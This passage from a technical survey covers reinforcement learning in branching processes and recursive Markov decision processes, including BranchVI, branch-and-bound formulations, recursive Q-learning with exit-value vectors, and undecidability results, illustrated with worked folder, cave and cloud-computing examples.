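Drug A is slightly better, with a 30.9 per cent chance of resistance against 31.6 per cent for drug B. Drug B makes each mutation less likely but leaves more cells that can mutate.

In both cases the equation has only one solution between 0 and 1. When an equation has several, the largest is the correct one here, whereas for extinction it is the smallest. Etessami and colleagues approximate the largest solution in polynomial time, but comparing it exactly with a threshold is again at least as hard as PosSLP. A controller who wants to avoid the bad type always has an optimal policy that assigns one fixed action to each type. A controller who wants some type to appear may have no optimal policy, only policies that come as close as desired to the best probability.

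One of their results is that whether the best probability of reaching a type is exactly 0 or exactly 1 depends only on which offspring are possible, so it can be determined even when the offspring probabilities are uncertain. By contrast, whether extinction is certain can depend on the exact probabilities, since raising the interrupts' spawning probability from 0.5 to 0.51 makes their extinction uncertain. Etessami and colleagues also consider cell types whose response to the drugs is unknown, and let an imaginary opponent choose these cells' behaviour. This gives a worst-case guarantee, but they do not provide a polynomial-time algorithm for approximating its value.

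### Trees of limited depth

*Branching Reinforcement Learning* (Du and Chen, 2022) quantifies how much reward a learner loses while learning, in a related model where the branching stops after H steps. Convergence in the limit does not measure this loss. In the paper's main example, a customer of an online shop sees a list of m product categories and may click on several of them. Each click earns a reward and opens a further list, so a single visit forms a tree instead of a path.

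The analysis assumes that the customer clicks on each item with probability at most 1/m. On average, each open page then leads to at most one further page, and a visit opens at most H pages. An average of one further page is also the threshold at which the expected time for an interrupt becomes infinite, but here the tree stays finite because it stops at depth H. Du and Chen also show that the mean squared number of pages is at most 3H². Very large trees are therefore rare enough for sampling to work, even though a full tree would have exponentially many pages.

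Under this assumption, the algorithm BranchVI has a regret of order H · √(SNK), apart from logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, N the number of items and K the number of visits. Regret here measures lost reward instead of excess cost. For some models, every algorithm has at least this much regret, so little improvement is possible when K is large.

If click probabilities may exceed 1/m, Du and Chen's lower bound contains a much larger factor. With lists of 10 items, click probabilities of up to 0.2 and a depth of 20, each page can lead to two others on average, and the factor is about a million, where the earlier bound has 20. Distinguishing the best item from a slightly worse one takes many trials, and every mistake near the root affects all the pages that would have followed.

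BranchVI estimates the click and transition probabilities and adds a bonus for items it has seldom tried. The value of a list is the sum of the values of its items, so BranchVI stores a value for each item and can assemble the best list without evaluating every possible list. With 100 items and lists of 10, there are about 17 trillion possible lists.

In simulations averaged over 50 runs of 5,000 visits, BranchVI had lower regret and ran faster than two adaptations of standard algorithms. The simulations used six states, a depth of 6 and lists of two items out of 10 or 15. Du and Chen built the competing methods themselves because none existed for this model, so the comparison is only modest evidence for BranchVI.

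Du and Chen also study learning without rewards. A second algorithm learns a model accurate enough to plan within ε of the optimum, with a stated confidence, for any reward chosen later. The number of visits it needs is polynomial in all the parameters and grows like 1/ε². This is a PAC guarantee, which Hahn and colleagues' theorem does not provide. Du and Chen get it by limiting the depth and the click probabilities, and their algorithms are not model-free.

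### Entities that affect one another

Much of the later work on tree-shaped episodes concerns branch and bound, the standard method for optimisation problems with whole-number variables. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement. If the result sets a variable to 2.5, the solver creates two subproblems, with the variable at most 2 in one and at least 3 in the other. The learner chooses which variable to split to keep the tree small. *TreeDQN* (2023) defines the value of a subproblem as its reward plus the sum of its children's values. With a reward of −1 per subproblem, this value is minus the size of the tree that starts at that subproblem.

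But subproblems are not independent, because they share the best solution found so far. In a minimisation problem, suppose that no solution of subproblem A can have an objective value below 10. The solver discards A if it has already found a solution with value 9 elsewhere, but if its best value so far is 12, it has to explore A, perhaps through hundreds of further subproblems. The size of A's subtree therefore depends on what the solver has found in other branches.

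Strang, Alès and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound*, show that adding values is still valid when the solver searches depth first, finishing one subproblem before it opens the next. The best solution found in a finished subproblem does not depend on how the solver split it, so each later subtree depends only on the choices made within it and on the best solution known when it begins. Depth-first search is the only order that guarantees this.

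The guarantee requires depth-first search. Strang and colleagues note that Parsonson and colleagues (2022) found that this search order seriously harms learned policies, and abandoned both it and the theory. Strang and colleagues treat the entire tree as the state of an ordinary MDP and use depth-first search to break the tree's value into parts. On four benchmarks, their agent beat earlier reinforcement learning agents but remained behind agents that imitate an expert rule. *SORREL* (2024) avoids the restriction on search order by changing the reward. The reward for each split is the improvement from the parent's bound to the lower of its children's bounds, which does not involve the size of the tree.

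In some biological problems, no change of order or reward removes the interaction. *Chlamydia* bacteria live inside a host cell in two forms, one that divides and one that can infect new cells. *Branching model with state dependent offspring distribution for Chlamydia spread* (2023) looks for the strategy that leaves the most infectious bacteria when the host dies. In one version of the model, the host's chance of dying in each generation depends on how many bacteria of both forms it contains. Every new bacterium then affects the prospects of all the others, so the value of a population is a function h(x, y) of the two counts rather than a sum over its members. For up to 100 bacteria of each form, there are about 10,000 values to compute instead of two. The calculation is still possible because the paper assumes that the host dies within a fixed number of generations, so one can work backwards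 from the last generation.

Other interactions matter only in small populations. *The minimal hitting probability of continuous-time controlled Markov systems with countable states* (2024) minimises the probability of extinction when the available actions depend on population size but are the same for all sizes from m upwards. A larger population must fall to m before it can die out, so its extinction probability is the probability of falling to m times the extinction probability from m. The extinction probabilities for sizes 1 to m are the unique solution of a finite set of equations.

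## Procedures that call themselves and have one way to return

A procedure that calls itself creates more calls, much as a member of a population produces offspring. The members of a population all act at once, whereas a program handles one call at a time and stores on the call stack where to continue when that call returns.

### Components, boxes and the stack

Etessami and Yannakakis, in *Recursive Markov Decision Processes and Recursive Stochastic Games*, define a recursive MDP as a finite collection of components, each a small MDP that works like a procedure. A component has entries, where it can start, and exits, where it can finish. It also contains boxes, each representing a call to some component, possibly the one that contains the box.

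When a run reaches a box, it puts the box on top of the stack and jumps to an entry of the called component. When it reaches an exit, it terminates if the stack is empty. Otherwise, it takes the top box off the stack and continues from that box's return port, just after the call. A state of the full model therefore consists of the stack and the current position.

Different exits act as different return values, so a component with a single exit returns no result. This makes it much easier to analyse than a component with several exits, for which the basic questions are undecidable.

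Suppose a program has to search a folder on a disk. Each folder contains two subfolders with probability 0.3 and none otherwise. The program can scan a folder, which takes one minute, and then call itself on the first subfolder and then the second, if there are any. Or it can hand the folder to an indexing service, which takes three minutes to process the folder and everything inside it. The reward is −1 per minute. This model has one component with one entry, one exit and two boxes, b1 and b2, for the two calls.

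| Event | Stack afterwards | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the main folder, find subfolders A and B | empty | −1 |
| Call on A | b1 | −1 |
| Scan A, find nothing, return | empty | −2 |
| Call on B | b2 | −2 |
| Scan B, find subfolders C and D | b2 | −3 |
| Call on C | b2, b1 | −3 |
| Scan C, find nothing, return | b2 | −4 |
| Call on D | b2, b2 | −4 |
| Scan D, find nothing, return | b2 | −5 |
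| Return from B | empty | −5 |
| Reach the exit with an empty stack | run ends | −5 |

The program scans five folders in this run, each from the same line of code but with a different stack. Folders can be nested to any depth, so infinitely many stacks are possible.

### A large finite model is still finite

A model with calls can still be finite. Hahn and colleagues, who brought recursive MDPs to reinforcement learning in their 2022 paper, give an example with n components. The correct action in the first component earns a reward of 1 and ends the call. In every other component, the correct action calls the component below twice and then earns a reward of 1. The value of each of these components is therefore 1 more than twice the value of the one below, so the values from the bottom up are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, up to 2ⁿ − 1 for the top component.

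With 20 components, the best run earns a total reward of 1,048,575. An ordinary MDP for this task needs at least that many states, because each possible amount of remaining reward requires its own state. The recursive description is far shorter, but a finite MDP can still represent the task exactly because the stack never holds more than 19 calls.

Much of hierarchical reinforcement learning, which divides a task into subtasks, works with such bounded models. One can expand them into an ordinary MDP or accept policies that are optimal only within each subtask. The folder program can nest calls to any depth, so no finite MDP represents it exactly. A limit of 20 nested calls would allow about two million possible stacks and give wrong answers for deeper folders. Hahn and colleagues mention earlier work on molecule design that imposed such a limit.

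### The value of a call

Write E for the best expected total reward from the entry of a component. In a single-exit model, the value of a call is

value of the call = value of the called component's entry + value of the return port

This equation holds because the call is certain to return if every policy terminates, and with only one exit, it always returns to the same place. What happens inside the call doesn't affect the rewards available afterwards, so the controller can maximise the rewards during and after the call separately. At every other point, the value is the usual maximum over actions of the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next position.

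In the folder program, the second return port leads straight to the exit and has value 0. The first leads to the second call, so its value is E. Starting the first call is therefore worth E + E, and

E = max(−1 + 0.3 · 2E, −3)

The solution is E = −2.5, so the program should scan every folder, which takes 2.5 minutes on average against three for the service.

The best action doesn't depend on the stack. Three more waiting folders lower the expected total by 7.5 whether the program scans the current folder or hands it over, so they don't change which action is better. Hahn and colleagues call policies that ignore both the stack and the history "stackless", and prove that the solution of the equations always yields an optimal stackless policy. The argument relies on adding up rewards. If the whole search had to finish within ten minutes, the amount of waiting work could change the best choice.

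### Learning without storing the stack

Recursive Q-learning turns these equations into a learning rule. For single-exit models, it keeps one table entry for each position and action. After an action that earns reward r, it moves the entry towards a target that depends on what happened:

- If the action starts a call, the target is r plus the best entry at the start of the called component plus the best entry at the return port.
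- If the action leads to the exit, the target is r alone.
- Otherwise the target is r plus the best entry at the next position, as in ordinary Q-learning.

When a call starts, the learner includes the value of the work after the call in its table entry, so it must not add that value again when the call returns.

Suppose the entry for scanning is −2, the best entry at the first return port is also −2, and the learning rate is 0.1. The program scans a folder and finds two subfolders. The target is −1 − 2 − 2 = −5, and the new entry is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3. If the folder had no subfolders, the target would have been −1 and the new entry −1.9. Since 30 per cent of folders have subfolders, the entry moves to −2.02 on average, a small step towards the correct value of −2.5.

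The learner must detect when a call starts and identify where it will return, but it doesn't estimate any probabilities. The table stays the same size however deep the calls go.

Hahn and colleagues prove that the table converges to the optimal values if the learner tries every action at every position infinitely often and the learning rates satisfy the conditions of Watkins and Dayan. The theorem requires only that the table be finite, so the underlying MDP may have infinitely many states.

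The usual contraction argument fails here, as it did for populations. Hahn and colleagues instead use the expected length of a run. If that length is finite, applying the equations repeatedly shrinks the errors. In the folder program, an error of 1 in E becomes 0.6 after one pass through the procedure and 0.36 after two.

### Every policy has to finish

A policy is proper if the expected number of steps to termination is finite. The theorem requires all policies to be proper.

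To see what can go wrong, suppose that folders contain subfolders with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3. Each scan then leads to 1.2 further scans on average, so the expected time for scanning everything is infinite. The equation becomes

E = max(−1 + 1.2E, −3)

and has two solutions, −3 and 5. The correct one is −3, which means using the service. The other is absurd, because no reward in the model is positive, but a learner can still be misled by it. If its guesses for E and for the first return port are both 6, the average target for scanning is −1 + 0.6 × 12 = 6.2, so the guess for E tends to rise even further.

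Positive costs solved this problem for populations. With costs in place of negative rewards, the two solutions are 3 and −5, and a sum of positive costs cannot be −5. Policies that never finish can therefore be allowed, since their cost is infinite. *Recursive stochastic games with positive rewards* (Etessami, Wojtczak and Yannakakis, 2019) proves the corresponding result for single-exit recursive MDPs. If the probabilities are known and every step has a strictly positive reward or cost, an algorithm finds the exact optimal total, which is either rational or infinite, in polynomial time.

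Hahn and colleagues' 2022 theorem, by contrast, requires proper policies but allows rewards of either sign. For instance, the folder program could earn 5 for the disk space it frees each time it finishes a pair of subfolders. With the original probability of 0.3, the equation for scanning becomes E = −1 + 0.3(2E + 5), so E is 1.25. If a policy could run forever with rewards of both signs, the running total might never converge. It could, for example, alternate between 1 and 0.

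The equations for populations and for single-exit programs have the same form, because a call corresponds to an offspring. However, a program makes its calls in order. Suppose it calls procedure A and then procedure B, where A can loop forever at no cost and B always accumulates infinite cost. A controller minimising the total cost stays in A, so the total is zero. In a population, A and B would exist at the same time, and the total would be infinite. Etessami and colleagues show in the 2019 paper that such differences disappear when all costs are strictly positive, because a call that never returns then itself has infinite cost.

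An engineer can make some models proper, but not all, by ending each call early with a small probability. Suppose a procedure always calls itself twice, and the current call now ends with probability 0.01 before each of the two. The first call then happens with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.98, so each call still makes about 1.97 further calls on average. The probability of ending early would have to exceed about 0.38 to make the expected total finite. For a procedure that calls itself only once, any positive probability is enough.

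If the transition probabilities are known, the 2019 algorithm can check whether all policies are proper. With a reward of 1 for every step, it computes the largest possible expected total, and if that total is finite, every policy is proper. A model-free learner cannot run this check because it does not have the probabilities.

### How much data is enough

Hahn and colleagues also prove a PAC result for single-exit models. Their method estimates the transition probabilities from samples and then solves the estimated model by linear programming. It needs an upper bound K on the expected number of steps to termination from any position with an empty stack. This bound must hold for every policy and remain valid if the probabilities change slightly.

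If the estimated probabilities differ from the true ones by at most η in total, and every reward is at most R in absolute value, the optimal values differ by at most 2ηK²R. Halving a sampling error takes four times as much data, so the number of samples required grows like the fourth power of K. It is still polynomial in K, R and the desired accuracy.

For the folder program, R is 3, and K is 20 if each call and each return counts as a step. The bound guarantees an error of at most 0.1 minutes only if the subfolder probability is accurate to about 0.00002. By Hoeffding's inequality, reaching that accuracy with 95 per cent confidence takes about four billion scans.

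Far fewer scans are actually needed. When the subfolder probability is near 0.3, an error of 0.008 in estimating it changes the expected time by about 0.1 minutes, so roughly 29,000 scans are enough. The theorem shows that the amount of data stays manageable in principle, but its formula does not predict well how much a particular program needs.

### A cave without a bottom

Hahn and colleagues tested recursive Q-learning on a cave with infinitely many levels of two alternating types. Each level is a grid. The agent has fallen in without climbing gear, and one type of level has gear at a known position. Some squares are traps, which move the agent to a random position and, with probability 0.5, drop it to the next level. Each step gives a reward of −1, so the agent should leave as quickly as possible.

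The agent can only go down until it has the gear, which protects it from traps and lets it climb out of a level from the square where it landed. The agent also has a 0.01 chance of coming up from the current level with the gear, which is the early ending of calls described above. A level works like a procedure with one exit because the agent always comes back up with the gear.

The agent can walk around the traps or take the direct route across them, which may drop it through any number of levels. With a drop probability of 0.5, the direct route is better on average. In ten training runs of about 200,000 steps each, recursive Q-learning converged to this policy, while ordinary Q-learning's policy did not improve. The theorem does not guarantee this convergence, because it requires the learning rate to shrink and the runs kept it fixed at 0.2.

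The ordinary learner used the same learning and exploration rates and no discounting. It treated calls and returns as normal transitions, so its state apparently included the agent's position in the current level but not the stack.

The folder program shows how this can lead to a wrong policy. Suppose the indexing service takes two minutes instead of three. Using it for every folder is now best, because scanning a folder and handing any subfolders to the service takes 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2 minutes on average. An ordinary learner that uses the service for nearly every folder estimates only 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6 minutes for scanning, because it treats a call as a step to one new folder and leaves out the second one still waiting. It therefore switches to scanning.

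Once the learner scans every folder, many exits lead back to unfinished work. It averages this work into the value of the exit, about −1.07. It then estimates that the service takes 3.07 minutes and scanning takes 2.5, so it keeps scanning, although this takes half a minute longer than the best policy.

The cave experiment is therefore good evidence that a learner should not ignore calls and returns. It does not show how recursive Q-learning compares with a learner that sees the height of the stack or its top few boxes, or with a neural network that has memory. A learner that saw the entire stack would face a true MDP, but its table would need infinitely many entries.

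### Deciding whether a program finishes

Sometimes the controller's goal is termination. In a single-exit model, a run that starts at a call terminates if the call returns and the rest of the run terminates. Etessami and Yannakakis therefore multiply the probabilities of these two events, where the reward equation adds two values, and give the exit a probability of 1. If the folder program scans everything and the subfolder probability is 0.6, its probability t of finishing satisfies t = 0.4 + 0.6t². The growing backlog in the truncation example has the same equation, so the program finishes with probability 2/3.

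At a subfolder probability of exactly 0.5, the program finishes with probability 1, but its expected running time is infinite, so this policy is not proper. The simplest algorithm, which starts at 0 and applies the equation repeatedly, is also slow in this case. After k rounds its result is still about 2/k too low, so reaching an error of 0.001 takes roughly 2,000 rounds. In the worst case, the number of rounds needed for even one binary digit grows doubly exponentially with the size of the model.

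*Recursive Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2008) describes how to translate a branching process into a single-exit recursive model whose probability of termination equals the probability of extinction. Etessami and Yannakakis extend this correspondence to models with a controller, so the results for populations also apply to programs. An algorithm can approximate the best probability of termination in polynomial time, but comparing it exactly with a threshold is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem. There is always a stackless optimal policy, whether the controller wants the program to finish or to keep running. If no procedure makes another call after one has returned, the best probability is a rational number that an algorithm can compute exactly in polynomial time.

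More detailed specifications are much harder, even with one exit. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that, for some fixed LTL specification, no algorithm can decide for every single-exit model whether some policy satisfies it with probability 1. No algorithm can even approximate the highest probability of satisfying it to within a useful constant error. Part of the reason is that the specification's automaton can be in different states when a call returns, and what the controller should do next may depend on that state. In the product of the model and the automaton, these states act as different return values, so the product can have several exits even though the program has only one.

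## Procedures with several ways to return: a cloud computing program

When a procedure has several exits, its caller can continue differently depending on which one the call used. Hahn and colleagues' 2022 paper uses a cloud computing program whose interrupt routine can return 0 or 1. Two possible return values are enough to make the best action depend on the whole stack, and with more exits no algorithm can answer every question about the best policy exactly.

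### Three routines with one decision each

The program leaves one decision open in each of its three routines, and the learner has to fill them in.

- **The task.** The program can run the task in one piece, which costs 8, or split it into three subtasks. Splitting costs 0.5, and combining the results costs another 0.5.
- **A subtask.** A fast server costs 1 but crashes with probability 0.4, and then the subtask starts again. A reliable server costs 1.5. With probability 0.3 an urgent interrupt arrives there, which calls the interrupt routine and earns the program 0.2 in compensation.
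- **The interrupt routine.** An ordinary run costs 0.01. With probability 0.7 it finishes and returns 0. Otherwise a further interrupt hits it, and the routine calls itself twice, once for the new interrupt and once to repeat the run that failed. Instead of an ordinary run, the program can upgrade the task's priority for 0.2, and the routine then returns 1.

A routine that receives a 1 from one of its own calls returns 1 immediately and skips whatever it still had to do.

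Suppose first that the program never upgrades. The expected cost h of an interrupt satisfies h = 0.01 + 0.6h, so h = 0.025. A subtask on the reliable server then costs

1.5 − 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.025 = 1.4475

On the fast server it costs 1.667, the same as on the unreliable server in the earlier computing job. The split task costs 1 + 3 × 1.4475 = 5.3425 with the reliable server and 6 with the fast one, compared with 8 for the undivided task. Upgrading at every interrupt would raise the cost on the reliable server to 5.5. Hahn and colleagues report that the optimal policy is to use the reliable server without upgrades, with an expected total reward of −5.3425.

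### The ninth run

That policy is not quite optimal. When an interrupt routine is interrupted repeatedly, repeats pile up on the stack. If m runs are outstanding, including the current one, finishing them costs 0.025m on average. One upgrade costs 0.2 regardless of m, because the 1 passes up through all the pending interrupt calls and cancels their remaining runs. With nine outstanding, finishing costs 0.225 on average, so upgrading is cheaper. With eight, the two cost the same if the program never upgrades later, but continuing is slightly better because the program can still upgrade if the number reaches nine.

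The routine is at the same line of code in both cases, so a policy that ignores the stack cannot be exactly optimal here. A policy that uses only the last few calls cannot be exactly optimal either, because the waiting repeats can be anywhere in the chain of interrupts.

Unlike in single-exit programs, the best action here depends on the work waiting on the stack, because the result of a call determines how much of that work the program still has to do.

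The gain in this program is tiny because only about one interrupt in 1,500 leads to nine outstanding runs, and upgrading then saves just 0.025. The expected cost of the task falls from 5.3425 to about 5.342485, so the published value is correct to four decimal places. The stack would matter much more if each run of the interrupt routine were interrupted with probability 0.45 instead of 0.3. An interrupt would then cost 0.1 without upgrades, and the best policy would reduce this to about 0.061 by upgrading once five runs were outstanding.

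### A threshold question without an algorithm

Hahn and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute the best policy exactly for every recursive MDP, even when all the probabilities are known. Linear programming does this for single-exit models, but in general no algorithm can decide whether some policy has an expected total reward above a given number D. This holds even if every policy is proper, and also with discounted rewards.

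The proof uses probabilistic finite automata, which read a word letter by letter. After each letter, the automaton moves to a random state, with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state, so it accepts each word with some probability. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 2003 that no algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether it accepts at least one word with a probability above one half.

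This is difficult because the whole word must be fixed before the machine starts. For example, suppose the letter "toss" moves the machine to state A or B with equal probability. The letter "guess A" then leads to acceptance from A and rejection from B, and "guess B" does the opposite. Someone who could watch the machine would always guess correctly, but any word written in advance succeeds at most half the time.

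A recursive MDP can simulate this. It has one box for each letter and one exit for each state of the machine. The controller chooses the word in reverse by making nested calls. To choose "toss" followed by "guess A", it first calls the box for "guess A" and, inside that call, the box for "toss". It then takes a special action that leaves the innermost call through the exit for the machine's initial state. After that, the controller has no choices left. When the "toss" call returns, a random transition picks A or B, and the "guess A" call returns through the matching exit. The program then applies "guess A" to the state for that exit. A run that ends at the accepting exit with an empty stack gets a reward of 1, and every other run gets 0.

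All the decisions therefore come before any of the relevant random events. The best expected reward equals the highest probability with which the machine accepts a word. An algorithm that could compare this reward with one half would solve the unsolvable problem.

To make every policy proper, Hahn and colleagues add an exit called the exit lane. At each choice of a letter, the run enters the exit lane with a fixed small probability. The exit lane of a call leads straight to the exit lane of its caller, so all pending calls return one after another without reward. Madani and colleagues' result also covers machines that stop at random in this way.

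### Close estimates are still possible

The theorem rules out exact comparisons, but estimates can be as accurate as the user likes. Suppose the run enters the exit lane with probability 0.01 at each letter. On a word of more than about 460 letters, it then has less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding the exit lane. Checking every shorter word therefore gives the best acceptance probability to within 0.01, and checking longer words as well reduces the error further. In practice, even the shorter words are far too many to check.

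Such estimates settle many threshold questions, but not all. Suppose we want to know whether any policy for the cloud program costs less than 5.3425. An estimate of the best cost that is accurate to within 0.001 leaves this open, but one accurate to within 0.000005 shows that the answer is yes. If the best cost were exactly 5.3425, the answer would be no, but no estimate with a positive error could show this.

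Hahn and colleagues prove that the best value is PAC-learnable if the user can supply certain bounds in advance. The expected number of steps must stay below a common limit for all policies, even if the transition probabilities change slightly. The user must also know a limit b on the absolute expected reward of every policy. Finally, the stack has to shrink on average. Its expected height after k steps must be at most

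c − μ · (expected number of the first k steps in which the run is still going)

for some known numbers c and μ. Since the height can't be negative, this condition limits the expected length of a run to c/μ steps. The learner can then cut every run off at a calculated depth, which leaves a finite MDP, and learn that with standard methods. A user without these bounds would not know where to cut.

The theorem does not guarantee that this can be done efficiently. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, cutting runs off after about 690 steps changes the value by at most 0.1. To limit the further error to 0.1, the paper's bound for discounted rewards requires transition probabilities accurate to about 0.00001. But if a program can make either of two calls at every second step, a model unrolled to that depth contains more than 10¹⁰⁰ different stacks. If we convert the same discount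 factor into values for b, c and μ, as the paper suggests, the formula in the general proof for undiscounted rewards cuts runs off after about 10 million steps and requires an accuracy of about 10⁻¹⁷.

### Programs that may never finish

Etessami and Yannakakis study the probability of finishing at a particular exit. They do not require proper policies, and without that condition even rough estimates can be impossible. They give a small example with two exits, one good and one bad. The controller can either call the same component again or return through the bad exit. If a call returns through the good exit, so does its caller. If it returns through the bad exit, a fair coin decides which exit the caller uses.

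After n nested calls, the run ends at the bad exit only if n coin tosses in a row go wrong. Ten calls give a success probability of 0.999, and more calls always improve it, so the best probability is 1 but no policy attains it. A policy that makes the same choice every time has a success probability of 0, because it either calls forever or takes the bad exit at once. (Choosing at random does much better. A controller that makes another call with probability 0.99 succeeds about 98 per cent of the time, without looking at the stack.)

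A small risk of abandoning the run limits how many calls are worth making. If each call had a 1 per cent chance of sending the run into an exit lane, n calls would succeed with probability 0.99ⁿ · (1 − 1/2ⁿ). Six calls would then be best, with a success probability of about 92.7 per cent, and further calls would lower it.

Without such a risk, there is no general limit on how long a useful plan can be. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that no algorithm can distinguish models in which some policy reaches the chosen exit with probability 1 from models in which the best probability is at most, say, 1 per cent, even if one of the two cases is guaranteed to hold.

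The safety goal is usually to keep the probability of a bad exit low. For any fixed limit strictly between 0 and 1, no algorithm can decide in every model whether some policy keeps the probability below that limit. The proof for this case does not rule out estimates. An algorithm can decide whether the controller can make the probability exactly 0. As with the shield for the bouncing ball, the answer depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. This problem is complete for exponential time, so every algorithm for it needs exponential time on some inputs.

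Etessami and Yannakakis also summarise later work on models with a single box. In these models, all pending calls are of the same kind, so the stack is only a counter, much like the length of a queue. Algorithms can decide whether the controller can make termination certain, and they can also approximate some of the best termination probabilities.

### A vector of exit values

To learn in models with several exits, Hahn and colleagues replace the stack with a short list of numbers. For each exit of the current component, the list gives the expected total reward after leaving through that exit. If two stacks give the same list, the same actions are best, because the rest of the run affects the present choice only through these values.

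Adding the same amount to every entry does not change the best action either. Suppose one action earns nothing and leads to the first exit, while another earns 5 and leads to the second. With exit values (10, 4), the actions are worth 10 and 9. With (16, 10), they are worth 16 and 15, so the first is better by 1 in both cases. With (10, 8), they are worth 10 and 13, so the second is better. The learner can therefore subtract the smallest entry from every entry, which turns both (10, 4) and (16, 10) into (6, 0).

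In the cloud program, suppose the interrupt arrives during the third subtask and the program never upgrades. Whichever result the routine returns, the program then receives 0.2 and loses 0.5 for combining the results, so the exit values are (−0.3, −0.3). In the first subtask, with two more waiting, the values are (−3.195, −3.195). Both lists become (0, 0), and the learner can use what it learned in one subtask in the others. Each waiting subtask widens the gap between the two exits by about 0.025, and the learner needs this gap to decide whether to upgrade.

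The lists also suit neural networks, which need inputs of a fixed size. If every exit value changes by less than some amount, the value of each position inside the call also changes by less than that amount. A network can therefore apply what it has learned from one list to similar ones.

### One update at a time

The general form of Recursive Q-learning keeps an entry Q(s, v, a) for each combination of position s, list of exit values v and action a. A run starts with an empty stack and all exit values set to zero. After an action that earns reward r, the algorithm moves the entry towards a target that depends on the type of step.

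1. **At a call,** the algorithm looks up its current estimate of the value at each return port. These estimates form a new list. It subtracts the smallest entry, m, from the whole list. The target is r + m plus the best entry at the start of the called component under the new list. The algorithm then puts the old list on a stack and continues with the new one.
2. **At a return,** the target is r plus the value that the current list gives for the exit taken. The algorithm then takes the previous list back from the stack.
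3. **At an ordinary step,** the target is r plus the best entry at the next position under the same list.

If a component has only one exit, the subtraction always leaves a list with a single 0, and m is the value of the return port. The procedure then reduces to the single-exit rule.

Consider an ordinary run of the interrupt routine with the list (0, 0), where the first number belongs to result 0. Suppose that the table already contains the correct values for a program that never upgrades. If no further interrupt arrives, the routine returns 0 and the target is −0.01. If one does arrive, the routine makes the first of its two calls. After a result of 0, it would still have to make the second, which is worth −0.025, and after a result of 1 it would be finished. The new list is (−0.025, 0), which becomes (0, 0.025) with m = −0.025. The target is

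−0.01 − 0.025 − 0.025 = −0.06

The second 0.025 is the cost of the call the routine is about to make. The average target is 0.7 × (−0.01) + 0.3 × (−0.06) = −0.025, so the entry stays at its correct value on average.

The algorithm still needs a stack while it runs, to recover the earlier lists. The policy, however, reads only the current list.

Hahn and colleagues prove that, in proper models, the list of exit values is an exact abstraction of the stack. They write one set of optimality equations with a value for every position and stack, and another with a value for every position and list. If both have solutions, the solutions agree at the start of a run, where the stack is empty and the list contains only zeros. A policy that is optimal from there in the second model is also optimal in the original. This does not contradict the undecidability theorem, because there are infinitely many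 possible lists and so infinitely many equations to solve.

### What the convergence theorem leaves out

For models with several exits, Hahn and colleagues prove convergence only when the model is deterministic. The table converges to the optimal values if all policies are proper, the learning rate is 1, and the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. Every sequence of choices in such a model must end, so the possible runs contain no loops. The values at the ends of runs become correct first, followed by those at earlier steps.

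With finitely many actions and no endless run, only finitely many stacks can occur from a given start. The theorem therefore applies only to models that one could also write out as a finite MDP, although that MDP might be huge.

The cloud program is random and has two exits, so the theorem does not cover it. The lists in the table come from the learner's own estimates. As those estimates change, new lists keep appearing and the old ones may never recur. In that case, the learner can't try every action under every list infinitely often, which the usual proof requires. Rounding the lists keeps the table small but merges situations with slightly different values, just as the heater's grid merges the temperatures in one cell. The version with neural networks has no convergence proof either.

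The undecidability theorem does not rule out a stronger convergence result, because a learner can keep getting closer to the best value without ever deciding whether that value is above a given threshold.

### The cloud experiment

Hahn and colleagues trained a table-based version on the cloud program, rounding the exit values to the nearest 0.001. They compared it with the same kind of ordinary Q-learning as in the cave experiment. Both methods used a constant learning rate of 0.02, took a random action 10 per cent of the time and did not discount. Each had ten training runs of 50,000 steps. The listed settings also include 100 test samples.

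The learning curves show the average total reward and the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Recursive Q-learning quickly reached the published optimum of −5.3425, while ordinary Q-learning oscillated around a worse policy.

As in the folder program, the ordinary learner includes the cost of unfinished work in its value for the end of a call, which probably explains the oscillation. The remaining cost is about 3.4 after the first subtask, 1.9 after the second and 0.5 after the third. The learner has a single estimate for all three, and it shifts with the latest outcomes. Using the fast server first and switching to the reliable one after a crash costs only 0.13 more than using the reliable one from the start, so these shifts can easily reverse which strategy the learner prefers.

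The experiment shows that the method can work on a random program with two exits, where no theorem guarantees that it will. But it is a weak test of the exit values, because a policy that never upgrades and ignores the stack is within 0.00002 of the optimum. Even with the best policy, the average of 100 test runs typically varies by about 0.014, so the curves cannot show whether the learner discovered when to upgrade. The learner also had little chance to discover this, because only about one task in 1,700 reaches nine outstanding runs. If a task takes ten steps, that would happen about three times in 50,000 steps. The variant in which interrupts recur with probability 0.45 would be a better test, because no fixed choice that ignores the stack comes close to the optimum for an interrupt in that variant.

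A different approach is to let the policy see only part of the stack. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies rewards computed by an automaton with a stack. The paper notes that policies that see the whole stack are poorly suited to table-based algorithms, especially in tasks that never end, because the stack may grow without limit, so it also defines policies that see only a bounded portion.

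With a bounded view, the learner faces a finite number of situations and doesn't have to estimate or round exit values. But the view may leave out information the learner needs. In the cloud program, a learner that saw only the last three calls could not distinguish three waiting repeats from eight, although it should upgrade only when there are eight. A learner that used exit values could distinguish the two cases if it had estimated those values accurately enough.

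## Tasks whose rules need an unbounded memory

The cloud program has infinitely many states because its routines can call one another to any depth. Even in a finite environment, the task specification can require a stack, and so infinitely many states, if it depends on an unlimited amount of history. For example, a robot on a small grid has only a few positions, but if it must return by exactly the route it took, the learner must record that route, which can be any length.

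### What a finite reward machine cannot count

A reward machine is a finite automaton that gives rewards based on the history of a run. In the definition used by *RM-VLM* (2026), the machine reads a label at each step, listing events such as "at the door". It then moves to its next state and gives the reward attached to that transition. For the task "fetch the parcel, then deliver it", the states could be "empty-handed", "carrying" and "done", with a reward of 1 for moving from "carrying" to "done". As with the two-room robot, the product of a finite environment and a reward machine is a finite MDP, so ordinary Q-learning works on it.

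A reward machine cannot keep track of an unlimited number of earlier events. Hahn and colleagues (2022) give the example of a robot with a battery. Each step at a charging station adds one unit of charge, and each move uses one. The robot has to reach a target without running out.

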